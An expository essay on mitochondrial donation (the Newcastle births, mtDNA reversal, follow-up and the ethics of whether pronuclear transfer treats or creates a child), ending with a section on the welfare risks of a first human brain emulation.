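The larger difference is that Australia chose to begin with a clinical trial, as the Nuffield Council had recommended for Britain. Mary Herbert, who led the Newcastle study, has moved to Monash University in Melbourne, partly to help introduce the technique there. Early in 2025 the licensing committee issued its first licence, which allows the fertility company Monash IVF to do preclinical research and train embryologists. The company needs a separate licence to treat patients in the trial.

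## The children born after mitochondrial donation

By April 2023 fewer than five children had been born in the UK after mitochondrial donation, according to a figure the HFEA gave *The Guardian*, reported in Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’*. Almost nothing about the children's health was public then. In July 2025 the Newcastle team published two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hyslop and colleagues covered the embryos and pregnancies, and *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) covered the health of the mothers and children. By then seven women had had eight children, four girls and four boys, and an eighth woman was pregnant.

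### Pregnancies after donation and after embryo testing

All the women had pronuclear transfer (PNT). Published totals for the number treated range from 19 to 25 because they refer to different stages of treatment, which BioNews sets out:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Approved by the HFEA | 32 |
| Eggs collected | 25 |
| Eggs injected with sperm | 22 |
| PNT carried out | 19 |
| Embryos available to transfer or freeze | 18 |
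| Clinical pregnancy | 8 |
| Gave birth by July 2025 | 7 |

The Newcastle papers calculate pregnancy rates from the number of women whose eggs were injected with sperm. On that basis, 8 of 22 women (36 per cent) had a clinical pregnancy, defined as one confirmed by ultrasound at seven weeks. In the same programme, 39 women had preimplantation genetic testing of their embryos instead. Sixteen (41 per cent) became pregnant, and they had 18 children. With groups this small, the difference between 36 and 41 per cent could easily be chance.

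Donation compares less favourably with testing when pregnancies are counted per embryo transfer. After donation, 8 of 40 transfers led to a clinical pregnancy (20 per cent), against 20 of 51 after testing (39 per cent). The rates per woman are similar largely because women in the donation group had more transfers, about 2.2 each compared with 1.6 for those who had embryos after testing. Doctors also transferred two embryos at once in nine of the testing cases and never after donation, which gave testing a small advantage. The difference per transfer is borderline statistically significant.

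Much of it comes from very early losses, in which a woman had a positive hormone test but no pregnancy at the scan. Six women lost a pregnancy this way after donation. Three of them later had a continuing pregnancy from another embryo, two with eggs from the same donor. Hyslop and colleagues infer that neither the mother's health nor a poor match between her nuclear DNA and the donor's mtDNA readily explains the losses. The sample is small, but if the inference is right, the procedure itself becomes the main suspected cause. None of the eight pregnancies that reached the scan ended in miscarriage. So if PNT does damage some embryos, the women seem so far to have borne most of the harm, as Schlesselman had expected for chromosome errors in IVF.

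Fertilisation was also less successful in the donation group. Only 49 per cent of these women's eggs fertilised normally, against 67 per cent in the testing group, and three women had no fertilised eggs. The clinic usually froze the women's eggs until a donor's fresh eggs were ready, and freezing may have harmed them. The mitochondrial fault may also have weakened them. If so, maternal spindle transfer (MST) might work better, because the sperm would enter an egg that already had healthy mitochondria.

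### How much of the mother's mtDNA the children had

The team measured the harmful variant in each child's blood at birth and, except in the twins, in urine. The standard test cannot detect levels below about 3 per cent.

| Disease in the mother's family | Mother's highest level | Child | Blood at birth | Urine at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle disease | 94% | Boy | 16% | 20% |
| Heart muscle disease | over 97% | Girl | 5% | 9% |
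| Heart muscle disease | over 97% | Boy | undetectable | undetectable |
| Blindness | over 97% | Girl | 12% | 13% |
| Blindness | 89% | Girl | undetectable | undetectable |
| Blindness | 82% | Girl | undetectable | undetectable |
| Blindness | over 97% | Identical twin boys | undetectable in both | not available |

More sensitive sequencing of blood from three of the five children with undetectable levels found between 0.06 and 0.17 per cent.

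Five of the eight children had mothers who carried the variant in all or nearly all of their mtDNA. Without donation, these children would have inherited it at close to 100 per cent, but the highest level among them was 12 per cent. Chance cannot explain such a large drop, even in five children. The evidence that PNT reduces the inherited variant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is safe.

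Newcastle Hospitals, the health service trust that runs the clinic, puts the threshold for symptoms from these variants at 80 per cent. Hyslop and colleagues are more cautious. They associate levels above 60 per cent with a greater risk of symptoms and, when testing embryos, prefer those below 30 per cent. All eight children had levels below 30 per cent in every sample.

McFarland and colleagues could test only tissues that were easy to reach and did not know whether these were representative of others. Levels can differ widely between tissues. In the mother of the boy with 16 per cent, the variant made up 36 per cent of the mtDNA in her blood, 79 per cent in her urine and 94 per cent in her muscle. Her son's tissues may not differ in the same way, but a low level in blood does not prove a low level in the heart, the organ at risk in his family.

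His figure of 16 per cent also understates how much of his mother's mtDNA he inherited. In the egg that supplied his nuclear DNA, only 68 per cent of the mtDNA carried the variant. If faulty and normal copies were carried over in that same proportion, about 24 per cent of the mtDNA in his blood came from his mother (16 ÷ 0.68).

### Carryover and reversal

Carryover is hard to avoid because mitochondria cluster around the pronuclei and move with them. Hyslop and colleagues tested 62 PNT embryos that were unsuitable for treatment and found that the variant made up an average of 1.2 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA, with a maximum of 3.9 per cent. British rules do not let the clinic measure this level in embryos intended for treatment, so nobody knows what it was in the embryos that became the eight children.

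For each transfer, the embryologists scored how much of the mother's cytoplasm came across, from 1 (low) to 4 (high), and these scores give indirect evidence of reversal. The transfers that led to the children with 12 and 16 per cent scored 1 and 2 respectively. Unused embryos that scored 1 had at most 1.6 per cent of the variant, and those that scored 2 had at most 2.8 per cent. If the two children began at similar levels, the variant's share rose more than fivefold in each of them before birth, so both probably had a partial reversal. BioNews concluded that neither carryover nor reversal had posed a significant problem in any of the eight children, which is fair as a statement about their health so far.

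Hyslop and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the mother's mtDNA copies itself faster than the donor's. A small advantage would be enough. If her share starts at 1 per cent and the ratio of her copies to the donor's grows by 10 per cent each time the mtDNA doubles, then after 50 doublings the ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times what it was, and her share is 54 per cent. Reducing carryover would delay this but not prevent it.

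The other possible cause is uneven distribution. The few mitochondria that are carried over may stay close together as the embryo divides, so that some cells receive many and most receive none. If the fetus happens to form from cells that received many, the child begins with a high level of them even though the embryo as a whole had a low one.

Of the two explanations, faster copying could continue after birth, while uneven distribution would have most of its effect in the first days of development. The girl who had 5 per cent in her blood at birth had no detectable level there at 18 months, and Newcastle Hospitals reports the same for her urine. This counts against a steady rise in either, at least for her combination of mtDNA.

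Before any of these births, the main evidence for reversal was that it had occurred in roughly 20 per cent of embryonic stem cell lines. The danger may be lower than this suggests, because such lines can descend from very few cells and growth in a dish favours the cells that divide fastest.

More direct evidence has since come from a Greek trial, published in 2023, that used MST to treat infertility in couples whose IVF had repeatedly failed. The trial had 25 participants and no control group, according to 刘 (2026) in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, a Chinese summary of an investigation by *Nature*. Six of the participants gave birth. According to Hyslop and colleagues, one of the six children had 40 to 60 per cent maternal mtDNA.

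These women were not being treated for mitochondrial disease, so the result did not mean that the child would fall ill. But if the mother had been homoplasmic for a harmful variant, the same result would have left the child with that variant at 40 to 60 per cent. That is below the 80 per cent threshold but well above the level Newcastle looks for in embryos. One case in six is compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 64 per cent, and the Greek team used a different technique from Newcastle's. The trial therefore proves that a large reversal can happen in a child, but does not establish how often.

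The HFEA's expert panel argued in 2016 that prenatal tests could help manage this risk, but none of the women in the Newcastle series chose to have one.

### What eight births can rule out

No Newcastle child had a level above the disease threshold at birth, but the true risk could still be substantial. Call the chance that any one child exceeds the threshold *p*. The chance that none of eight children does is then (1 − *p*)⁸. By the usual convention, a risk is too high to be compatible with the results if it would produce a run this good less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest risk that passes is

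*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

or 31 per cent. The calculation treats the eight children as independent, but the identical twins came from a single embryo. With seven embryos instead of eight children, the limit rises to 35 per cent.

Neither figure is an estimate of the risk. The low levels in the unused embryos suggest that the true rate is well below 31 per cent, though that inference depends on how well reversal is understood. Using births alone, the clinic would need 59 consecutive children below the threshold to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. The HFEA approved the first patients in 2018, and eight births followed in about seven years. At that rate, 59 births would take about 50 years.

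The same arithmetic applies to any other serious harm that has not appeared in the eight children, but only if doctors could have detected it when they looked.

### The children's illnesses

All eight children were healthy at birth, and five had no medical problems afterwards. One of the other three had a urinary tract infection that cleared up with antibiotics.

Another child began to have brief startles at seven months, jerking the head and neck and blinking. Doctors diagnosed myoclonic epilepsy of infancy, a rare condition that usually goes away by itself. The jerks stopped without treatment after three months, and the child's development remained normal. The standard test had found none of the mother's mtDNA in this child at birth.

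The third child had the most serious illness. The mother had heart disease caused by her mtDNA variant, and during pregnancy her blood triglycerides (a type of fat) rose to about 40 times the upper limit of normal. The baby had prolonged jaundice, a fatty liver and high blood fats, which a low-fat diet corrected within three months. At about four months, a heart scan showed an enlarged left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. Two cardiologists independently concluded that an abnormally fast rhythm had caused the enlargement. Drugs returned the ventricle to normal, and the doctors were slowly reducing the dose when the paper appeared.

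McFarland and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to tell whether donation caused any of this:

- Ordinary IVF is itself associated with more birth defects, especially of the heart.
- Some harmful mtDNA variants make complications of pregnancy more common, and these can affect the child.
- Diabetes or high blood fats in early pregnancy also increase the risk of heart defects.

The mother's mitochondrial variant is unlikely to have caused the child's heart problem. At birth, at most 5 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the child's blood carried the variant, which normally causes a progressive thickening of the heart muscle rather than a primary disturbance of rhythm. The mother's extremely high blood fats are a more plausible cause of the child's high blood fats, although extensive tests did not explain why hers were so high.

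Newcastle Hospitals also argues that harm from the procedure would be expected to affect the children more uniformly, but this argument is weak. IVF seems to modestly raise the rates of several different problems, and most IVF children have none of them. PNT could do the same, particularly since each child has a different combination of parents' and donor's DNA. However, there are many rare childhood illnesses, so finding one of them among eight closely observed children is not very surprising.

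Close observation makes it harder to compare these children with others. The child with the heart problem had no symptoms, and the same problem might have gone undiagnosed in a baby whose doctors had no reason to order a scan. The best comparison group would be the children born after embryo testing at the same clinic, because they were also conceived through ICSI and their mothers carried mtDNA variants. But Newcastle does not routinely follow them. The team knows of a heart defect in one of these 18 children, whose mother had diabetes during pregnancy, but cannot say how many minor conditions it would have found in the rest if it had monitored them as closely.

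Animal studies raise the possibility that a mixture of two kinds of mtDNA is harmful even when neither carries a disease variant. According to 刘's summary of the *Nature* investigation, a 2022 study found that mice with such a mixture looked healthy at birth but developed heart, blood pressure and muscle problems as young adults and later. Results in monkeys are more reassuring, as those born after MST have shown no detectable ill effects in long-term follow-up, according to the review *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*. Nobody knows whether mice or monkeys better predict the health of the three Newcastle children with a measurable mixture.

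### Follow-up to the age of five

The clinic's licence requires it to offer close monitoring of the pregnancy and follow-up of the child. The Newcastle programme has these main parts:

- measurement of the mother's variant in the newborn's blood and usually urine;
- a review by a children's heart specialist at three to six months, which the team introduced for every child after finding the rhythm problem;
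- a developmental assessment at 18 months, using the Bayley scales, a standard test of infants and toddlers that covers movement among other skills;
- further assessments up to the age of five.

All eight children were enrolled in the 18-month study, but McFarland and colleagues report completed assessments for only two, both normal. For most of the children, the statement that all eight were developing normally is therefore based on milestones at a younger age. The paper's abstract does not give the oldest child's age, but at least one child had been born by April 2023, so the oldest was at least two when the results came out.

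The clinic offers these checks, but parents can decline any of them. This follows the HFEA panel's advice to encourage families to take part. The children will probably never make the decision, because the planned assessments end before they are old enough to give or refuse meaningful consent. A later study could ask them as teenagers or adults, but only if someone had kept in touch with their families.

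Five years is too short to tell whether donation prevented these diseases. Five of the eight children have mothers with variants that cause Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which destroys central vision, typically in early adulthood, though many people with these variants never lose their sight. A five-year-old from one of these families would very probably see well with or without donation, so good eyesight at that age is almost no evidence that the treatment worked. The mtDNA measurements are better evidence, provided that levels of the variant stay low. Other variants can be fatal at very different ages within one family. One of the Newcastle mothers told the hospital that her first son had died at seven months, her brother in his twenties and her grandmother in her forties.

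*Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025), a post on the stem-cell blog The Niche, argues that the work needs decades of monitoring. It endorses a call by Glenn Cohen, a Harvard specialist in health law, for data on later generations as well. The case for collecting that data is strongest for the girls, since the one born with 12 per cent mutated mitochondrial DNA could have children with a higher level than her own.

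McFarland and colleagues say they are assessing the children's health and mtDNA "over the long term", but they do not set out a schedule beyond early childhood. An inexpensive next step would be to ask families for permission to link the children's health service records, as researchers have done for IVF, and to invite the children to renew or withdraw that permission at 16 or 18. Records would miss a rise in a child's level of the mother's mtDNA if it caused no symptoms, but they would show diseases that appear in adulthood, which examinations up to the age of five cannot detect.

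### Births and treatment elsewhere in 2026

Reports in 2026 still put the published Newcastle total at eight children. UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*, a short summary of reporting by the health news site STAT, describes the Australian trial as still in preparation. It also includes a warning from Bert Smeets, who studies mitochondrial disease at Maastricht University, that the public may wrongly see the technique as completely safe.

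Most of the reported growth in mitochondrial donation is in treating infertility, a use British law does not allow. The *Nature* investigation found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the technique to women without mitochondrial disease, often because their eggs were ageing. One clinic in Kyiv advertised a package from 7,400 US dollars. There is little evidence to support such offers. In the Greek trial, three of the six participants under 36 gave birth, but only three of the 19 aged 36 to 39 did. In a 2019 study, there was one birth among 30 participants. Neither study had a control group, nor did the New Jersey series. Mary Herbert, who led the Newcastle embryo work, called it fundamentally wrong to sell people who want children an expensive treatment without data to support it.

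The most recent reported birth also followed treatment for infertility. The Kazakh news outlet Zakon.kz reported in *43-летняя казахстанка родила генетически своего ребенка при помощи донорской яйцеклетки* that a 43-year-old woman gave birth to a healthy girl in Almaty on 10 October 2026 after four failed IVF attempts. Her doctors had moved the nucleus of her egg into a younger donor's egg, in a project with Shoukhrat Mitalipov, the biologist whose Oregon laboratory developed MST in monkeys. The report comes from a single outlet and includes no mtDNA measurements or plan for following the child.

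Doctors and scientists who spoke to *Nature* feared that many children had already been born after mitochondrial donation without long-term monitoring. Most of their mothers have no known harmful variant, so reversal is less dangerous for them than for the Newcastle children. But studying them could help show how often reversal happens and whether mixed mtDNA does harm. Newcastle has had too few births to settle either question. If a clinic takes no blood sample at birth, there is no baseline for later comparison.

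## Whether mitochondrial donation treats a child or creates one

Supporters of mitochondrial donation often describe it as a treatment for the child. Arthur Caplan, an American bioethicist, compared it to giving a sick embryo a new battery. If he is right, the same individual exists before and after the procedure and can be helped or harmed by it, as a patient can by an operation. But if the procedure determines which child comes to exist, the non-identity problem applies, and it is hard to say that the procedure has helped or harmed anyone.

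British law classes mitochondrial donation as "treatment", but the label does not settle whether the technique treats a child or creates one. Scott and Wilkinson (2017), in *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, point out that the HFEA can license only research, treatment and storage, so any use of the technique in patients counts as treatment. Clinics also test embryos under treatment licences, although testing does not cure them. The National Academies held that if mitochondrial donation treats anyone, it treats the prospective parents.

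### Before or after fertilisation

Wrigley, Wilkinson and Appleby (2015), in *Mitochondrial Replacement*, argue that pronuclear transfer (PNT) is a therapy and maternal spindle transfer (MST) is not. They start from what Parfit called the Origin View, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A person who grew from one egg and sperm could not have grown from a different pair.
2. MST comes before fertilisation and takes time, so the sperm that fertilises the rebuilt egg is almost certainly not the one that would have fertilised the untouched egg.
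3. MST therefore nearly always produces a different child from the one who would otherwise have been born.
4. PNT comes after a particular sperm has fertilised a particular egg, so the pair is the same whether or not embryologists go on to move the pronuclei.
5. PNT therefore changes the mitochondria of one individual, and can leave that individual better or worse off.

*Mitochondrial Replacement* allows one exception to the third step. If a clinic picked out a single sperm in advance and would have used it whether or not it performed MST, the child could be the same either way. Injecting sperm one at a time, as Newcastle does, makes this conceivable, but an embryologist has no medical reason to reserve a particular sperm.

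Wrigley and colleagues imagine a girl with mitochondrial disease who learns that her parents turned down a chance to avoid it. If they turned down MST, she has lost nothing, because MST would have given them a different child. If they turned down PNT, she can say that they harmed her, much as if her mother had refused a medicine she needed before birth. So if the two techniques are equally safe and effective, parents have a stronger duty to accept PNT, and clinics have a stronger duty to provide it. MST needs another justification, such as the view that it is better to have whichever possible child has the better prospects. Critics who object to choosing some lives over others have a stronger case against MST than against PNT, though Wrigley and colleagues take no position on whether the objection is sound.

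The argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. The Origin View implies that a different egg or sperm means a different person, but not that the same egg and sperm mean the same person. *Mitochondrial Replacement* concedes this in a footnote, because identical twins come from one egg and one sperm and are two people. To reach the fifth step, Wrigley and colleagues also need to assume that an embryo goes wherever its chromosomes go. After PNT, those chromosomes are in a cell that came almost entirely from the donor's egg, which a different sperm had fertilised. *The fragility of origin essentialism*, a reply in *Bioethics*, calls this assumption "chromosomal origin essentialism" and finds it especially dubious.

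The philosopher Matthew Liao rejects the assumption. *Lesbian motherhood and mitochondrial replacement techniques* (Cavaliere and Palacios-González, 2018) explains his view that an egg or embryo lasts only as long as it can regulate its own life processes, such as metabolism. The cytoplasm helps regulate these processes. On this view, embryologists end the old egg or embryo when they take out the nuclear DNA and start a new one when they put the parts together, so PNT and MST both create someone new. Cavaliere and Palacios-González also ask why identity should follow only the genes in the nucleus, since mitochondria have genes too.

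Philosophers also dispute whether anyone was ever a one-cell embryo. At the 16-cell stage, about six cells on the inside form the child's body, while the rest contribute to the placenta. Chunghyoung Lee argues that chance can decide which cells end up inside, so one fertilised egg could have become any of several different infants and is identical to none of them. If so, PNT cannot treat the child, because the child does not exist yet. Colgrove (2026), in *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms*, replies that most people are identical to the one-cell embryo they came from. But he also holds that an embryo includes the membrane around it. PNT leaves that membrane behind, so on his account it looks more like moving organs into another body than treating the embryo they came from.

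No experiment could decide between these theories. The claim that PNT is therapy depends on one of them, and it isn't obviously the best.

### The decision comes before the embryo

In *Are there moral differences between maternal spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer?*, Palacios-González (2017) accepts for the sake of argument that identity follows the nuclear DNA. He agrees that pronuclear transfer itself can then make an embryo better or worse off, but objects that Wrigley and colleagues overlook the decision to use the procedure.

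If a couple choose PNT, the egg and sperm that meet in the laboratory would almost certainly never have met had they tried to conceive at home. A couple who postpone PNT by a cycle will also have a different child, as will a couple who postpone natural conception by a month. There is usually no embryo to treat when a doctor offers PNT, so the duty to protect a particular child cannot be a reason to offer PNT instead of MST.

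MST and PNT still differ in the laboratory. Both the decision to use MST and the procedure itself affect who will exist, whereas with PNT only the decision does. The embryo already exists when it undergoes PNT, so the embryologists can harm it. Palacios-González gives the example of a woman with a mild mitochondrial disease whose embryo, L, undergoes PNT. If the transfer fails to prevent the disease and also causes lifelong pain, L is worse off than if the embryologists had left it alone. In a second example, a woman has irrevocably decided to destroy any embryo that does not undergo PNT. Her embryo, O, would have been destroyed without PNT, so it is no worse off even if PNT does more damage than the disease would have done, provided that O's life is worth living.

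Palacios-González thinks most real cases are like L's. I expect the opposite, though for a practical reason. Couples go through egg collection to avoid passing on the disease, and few would then ask for an untreated embryo.

For most embryos, the realistic alternative to PNT is therefore the one O faced, and even a successful transfer saves the embryo from being discarded more than from illness.

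### Healthy children and related children

Rulli (2017), in *The Mitochondrial Replacement ‘Therapy’ Myth*, objects to calling PNT or MST a therapy. She argues that a therapy helps someone who is ill or will be, whereas these techniques "merely create healthy children where none was inevitable". Creating them may have some value, but not the medical value of a cure. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Case Against Public Investment in Reproductive Genetic Modification* summarises an earlier article in which Rulli used this point to argue that the technique's social value does not justify public investment in the research.

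One could reply that some couples will have a child whatever happens, and that without mitochondrial donation a sick child is close to inevitable. For these couples, donation does prevent an illness, because one fewer sick child is born. But the healthy child is a different child from the one who would have been sick. The benefit is real, but it is like that of embryo testing, which few people would call a therapy for the child.

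If donation is not therapy, its defenders need another reason for it. *Mitochondrial Replacement Therapy*, an article on whose interests the technique serves, argues that the case rests mainly on parents' strong interest in having genetically related children free of the disease. Cavaliere and Palacios-González use a similar interest to argue for wider access. They reason that if donation cures nobody, its power to cure cannot justify limiting it to families with mitochondrial disease. They argue that reproductive freedom should also cover lesbian couples, in which one woman could supply the nuclear DNA and the other the mitochondria. At present one partner can supply the egg and the other carry the pregnancy, but the child is genetically related only to the first.

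Simkulet (2021), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, the Non-Identity Problem, and Genetic Parenthood*, replies that parents may have a right to pursue genetic relatedness and still be wrong to exercise it, given the medical risks. A right to reproductive freedom limits what the state may forbid, but it does not show that a risky way of having a child is a good choice when a safer way exists. *Is genetic relatedness worth the risks and costs of mitochondrial replacement*, a commentary from Progress Educational Trust, considers whether Singapore should permit donation. It finds the value of relatedness plausibly strong enough to support a right of access, but says that a country must still judge whether that value justifies the risks and costs.

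### One couple, four options

Suppose a woman is homoplasmic for a variant that will probably make her child seriously ill, though the child's life would still be worth living. She and her partner could conceive this month without treatment, or they could have PNT, MST or IVF with a donor's egg at a clinic some months later.

| Option | Child | Nuclear DNA | Main risk to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
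| No treatment | A | Both partners | Mitochondrial disease |
| PNT | B | Both partners | Carryover, reversal and effects of the procedure |
| MST | C | Both partners | Carryover, reversal and effects of the procedure |
| Donor's egg | D | The donor and the male partner | The ordinary risks of IVF |

Each of the four options leads to a different child. A, B and C have the same genetic parents, but they grow from different eggs or sperm, as brothers and sisters do. The couple's choice makes none of the four better or worse off. If A is ill, PNT could not have made A healthy. If B's level of the mother's mtDNA rises and B falls ill, B would not have been healthier without PNT, because B would not have existed. The exception is a disease so severe that life with it is worse than no life, which Wrigley and colleagues accept may be true of some mitochondrial disorders. In that case the couple would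 harm A by having A.

The risks to the adults also differ. In PNT and MST, both the intended mother and the donor take hormones and have eggs collected, while in standard egg donation only the donor does.

Wrigley and colleagues' argument does not apply to this couple, because it requires A and B to be the same child. It would apply to a couple who already had a frozen one-cell fertilised egg and meant to use it with or without PNT, a case that is possible but must be rare. If identity follows the chromosomes, PNT could spare that same child the disease, but MST could not, because fertilisation has already happened.

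Palacios-González's account fits the couple's situation better. At their first appointment, neither PNT nor MST would treat anyone. The techniques differ in this respect only later, when B exists as an embryo and the embryologists are about to move the pronuclei.

Rulli's argument applies to B, C and D alike. Wanting a healthy child gives the couple no reason to prefer B or C to D, who avoids both the mother's variant and the risks of the transfer. Simkulet's criticism is therefore relevant to this couple as well as to couples without mitochondrial disease. By choosing PNT over a donor's egg, they accept extra risks to B for the sake of a genetic link to the mother. B may come to value that link too, and has no other way to exist. The choice can be reasonable, but it is hard to describe as medical care for B.

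### What a review committee can weigh

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of risk differ. Among the children of 100 couples like this one, 80 would develop mitochondrial disease without treatment, and five would after PNT. A committee can fairly count this as 75 fewer sick children, but it cannot identify any child whom PNT cured, because different children would be born in each case.

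Eight children might fall ill instead of five if the embryologists carelessly carried over more of the mother's mtDNA. If the embryos are the same in both cases and identity depends on the chromosomes, three of those eight would have been healthy if the embryologists had been careful. They are victims in the ordinary sense, even if nobody can tell which three they are.

Some risks therefore have a definite victim:

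- The woman and the donor already exist, and hormones or surgery can harm them.
- Once there is an embryo, poor handling or poor care in pregnancy can harm the child it becomes. The later the mistake, the fewer theories of identity would deny this.
- After the birth, a missed diagnosis or a careless use of medical records harms a particular child on any theory.

Other decisions help to determine who will be born, and a committee can judge them only by comparing possible outcomes:

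- whether to offer PNT, MST or a donor's egg;
- which embryo to transfer, including whether to choose only males;
- whether to begin now or wait for better evidence.

In 2016, the HFEA's expert panel considered waiting until researchers understood reversal. Waiting would not have made the eight Newcastle children safer, because they would probably never have been born. Other children might have been born later at lower risk. That could still have been a good reason to wait, but not one based on the interests of those eight.

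The HFEA's approvals committee also compares different children, whether or not its members see it that way, because the child whose likely illness they consider is not the one the clinic hopes to create.

A careless transfer during PNT could harm a particular child. MST comes before fertilisation, and even a slight change in timing could bring a different sperm to the egg, so the same carelessness might harm no particular child. A committee that considered only harm to a particular child might therefore object to carelessness in PNT but not in MST, even though the child born after either mistake could be equally ill. The committee should demand the same care for both techniques, and for MST its reason has to be that a healthier child could have been born instead.

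## The first human brain emulation as a research subject

When Edwards and Steptoe began transferring embryos, other researchers had already produced live rabbits by IVF. A group that set out to emulate a human brain today would have no equivalent animal result, because nobody has yet built an emulation that fully reproduces an animal's brain activity and behaviour.

### Which brains researchers have mapped and simulated

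*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. Fluent conversation is therefore poor evidence that a computer is running an emulation of someone's brain.

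To build an emulation, researchers need a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them, and recordings of how the neurons behave. By September 2025 they had got this far:

| Species | Largest map that shows synapses | Neurons recorded individually at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about ten datasets | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, male and female | Tens of thousands |
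| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or 1% |
| Human | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients only |

The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104. A whole brain is about 1.4 million times larger, and its images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Recent zebrafish projects spent about 100 US dollars per neuron on mapping. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, projects that the cost will fall towards one dollar per neuron by 2030, and sets 100 billion dollars as the budget for a human connectome.

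Researchers have used the maps to build simulations. Models of the worm's nervous system, connected to a simulated body, reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain correctly predict how certain neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Supercomputers have also run networks close to the size of a human brain. But those networks use simplified neurons, and they cannot copy any particular person's wiring because nobody has mapped a human brain.

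Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap in recordings to outlast the gap in maps. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they must record a living one without damaging it. For a human emulation, they would have to infer most of the neurons' behaviour from their structure, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, reports expert forecasts of human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming that advanced AI does not speed up the work. Most of those forecasts are for an emulation that runs for a few seconds.

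### A first attempt, step by step

Suppose that a terminally ill volunteer agrees to a scan after her death. A first attempt might go like this:

1. While she is alive, researchers test her memory and abilities, ask about her past, and record what brain activity they safely can.
2. After her death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. This takes months.
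3. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes.
4. The researchers assign electrical and chemical properties to each neuron and synapse. These numbers are the model's parameters.
5. They connect the model to a simulated body, or to some simpler source of signals.
6. They run it for a few seconds, compare its activity with the recordings, adjust the parameters, and run it again.
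7. When the results look good enough, they let a run continue until the emulation can perceive, move and perhaps speak.

No emulation can suffer during the first five steps, because none is running yet. But mistakes in those steps would affect every later run.

Scanning and tracing errors could damage an emulation's memory. Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the published map of a fruit fly larva's brain appears to lack some of the brain's synapses. Since memories are thought to depend on synapses, similar gaps in a human map could erase or distort memories. Even a low error rate might do harm. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses, a common rough figure, missing one in a thousand would mean losing 100 billion.

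Wrong parameters might change how the emulation felt as well as what it remembered. Electron microscopes show little about the receptors and chemical messengers at a synapse, and most current models omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that helps regulate mood and alertness. An emulation with perfect wiring could conceivably wake in a state like panic or delirium, though nobody can say how likely that is.

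The researchers also have to choose the length of the small time jumps in which a computer advances the model. Linssen and Koene warn that if the jumps are too long, neurons start to fire together artificially. Abnormal synchrony also occurs in epileptic seizures, though this artefact wouldn't necessarily feel like a seizure. Halving the length of the jumps typically doubles the computing required, so a group with little money would be tempted to keep them long.

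Missing body signals are another danger. A living brain constantly receives information from the skin, lungs, heart and gut, and hormones reach it through the blood. Without good substitutes for these signals, an emulation might feel paralysed or unable to breathe, or it might feel nothing unusual.

The sixth step is the most troubling, because researchers would learn which parameters were wrong by running the model with them. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding imperfect emulations during this kind of selection as one of the field's ethical problems. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a prediction, apparently by the researcher Carl Shulman, that experiments altering emulations would leave most of them cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

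Nearly all embryos with a chromosome abnormality die long before they could have experiences. An emulation with gross errors might likewise produce no activity or only noise, but one with moderate errors would run for as long as the computer did, because emulation has no safeguard equivalent to miscarriage.

Cost would also favour short runs. The forum post estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. A ten-second trial would cost at most about 220 dollars, but a year of continuous running would cost 175 million to 700 million dollars. A group could therefore afford thousands of trials long before it could afford to give the resulting person a year of life.

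### Testing fidelity

Linssen and Koene propose many tests to decide whether an emulation has enough fidelity, which they define as how closely it matches the person whose brain was scanned. Some tests would compare the network's activity with measurements from living brains, such as how often neurons fire and how they respond to a stimulus. Others would come from psychology, such as the N-back task, a test of working memory. In this task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a set number of places earlier. Researchers could also ask the emulation about events that only the scanned person would remember.

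A high score would not always be a good sign, because a faithful emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene would give the first tests immediately after the emulation starts, because its personality and goals might later change in response to its new situation. They concede that there is no agreement on which tests to use or what score to require, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

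Their proposal is a sensible way to measure resemblance, but it does much less to protect the subject. Both kinds of test need a running emulation, so the subject would already be exposed to the errors the tests were meant to find. An embryologist, by contrast, can test an embryo before transfer, when it cannot feel anything. The tests also do not directly measure distress. An emulation in constant pain might still do well at the N-back task, while one that could not move or speak would fail every behavioural test whether it was suffering or felt nothing. Researchers could not tell which from its neural activity, because they cannot in general read what such activity means.

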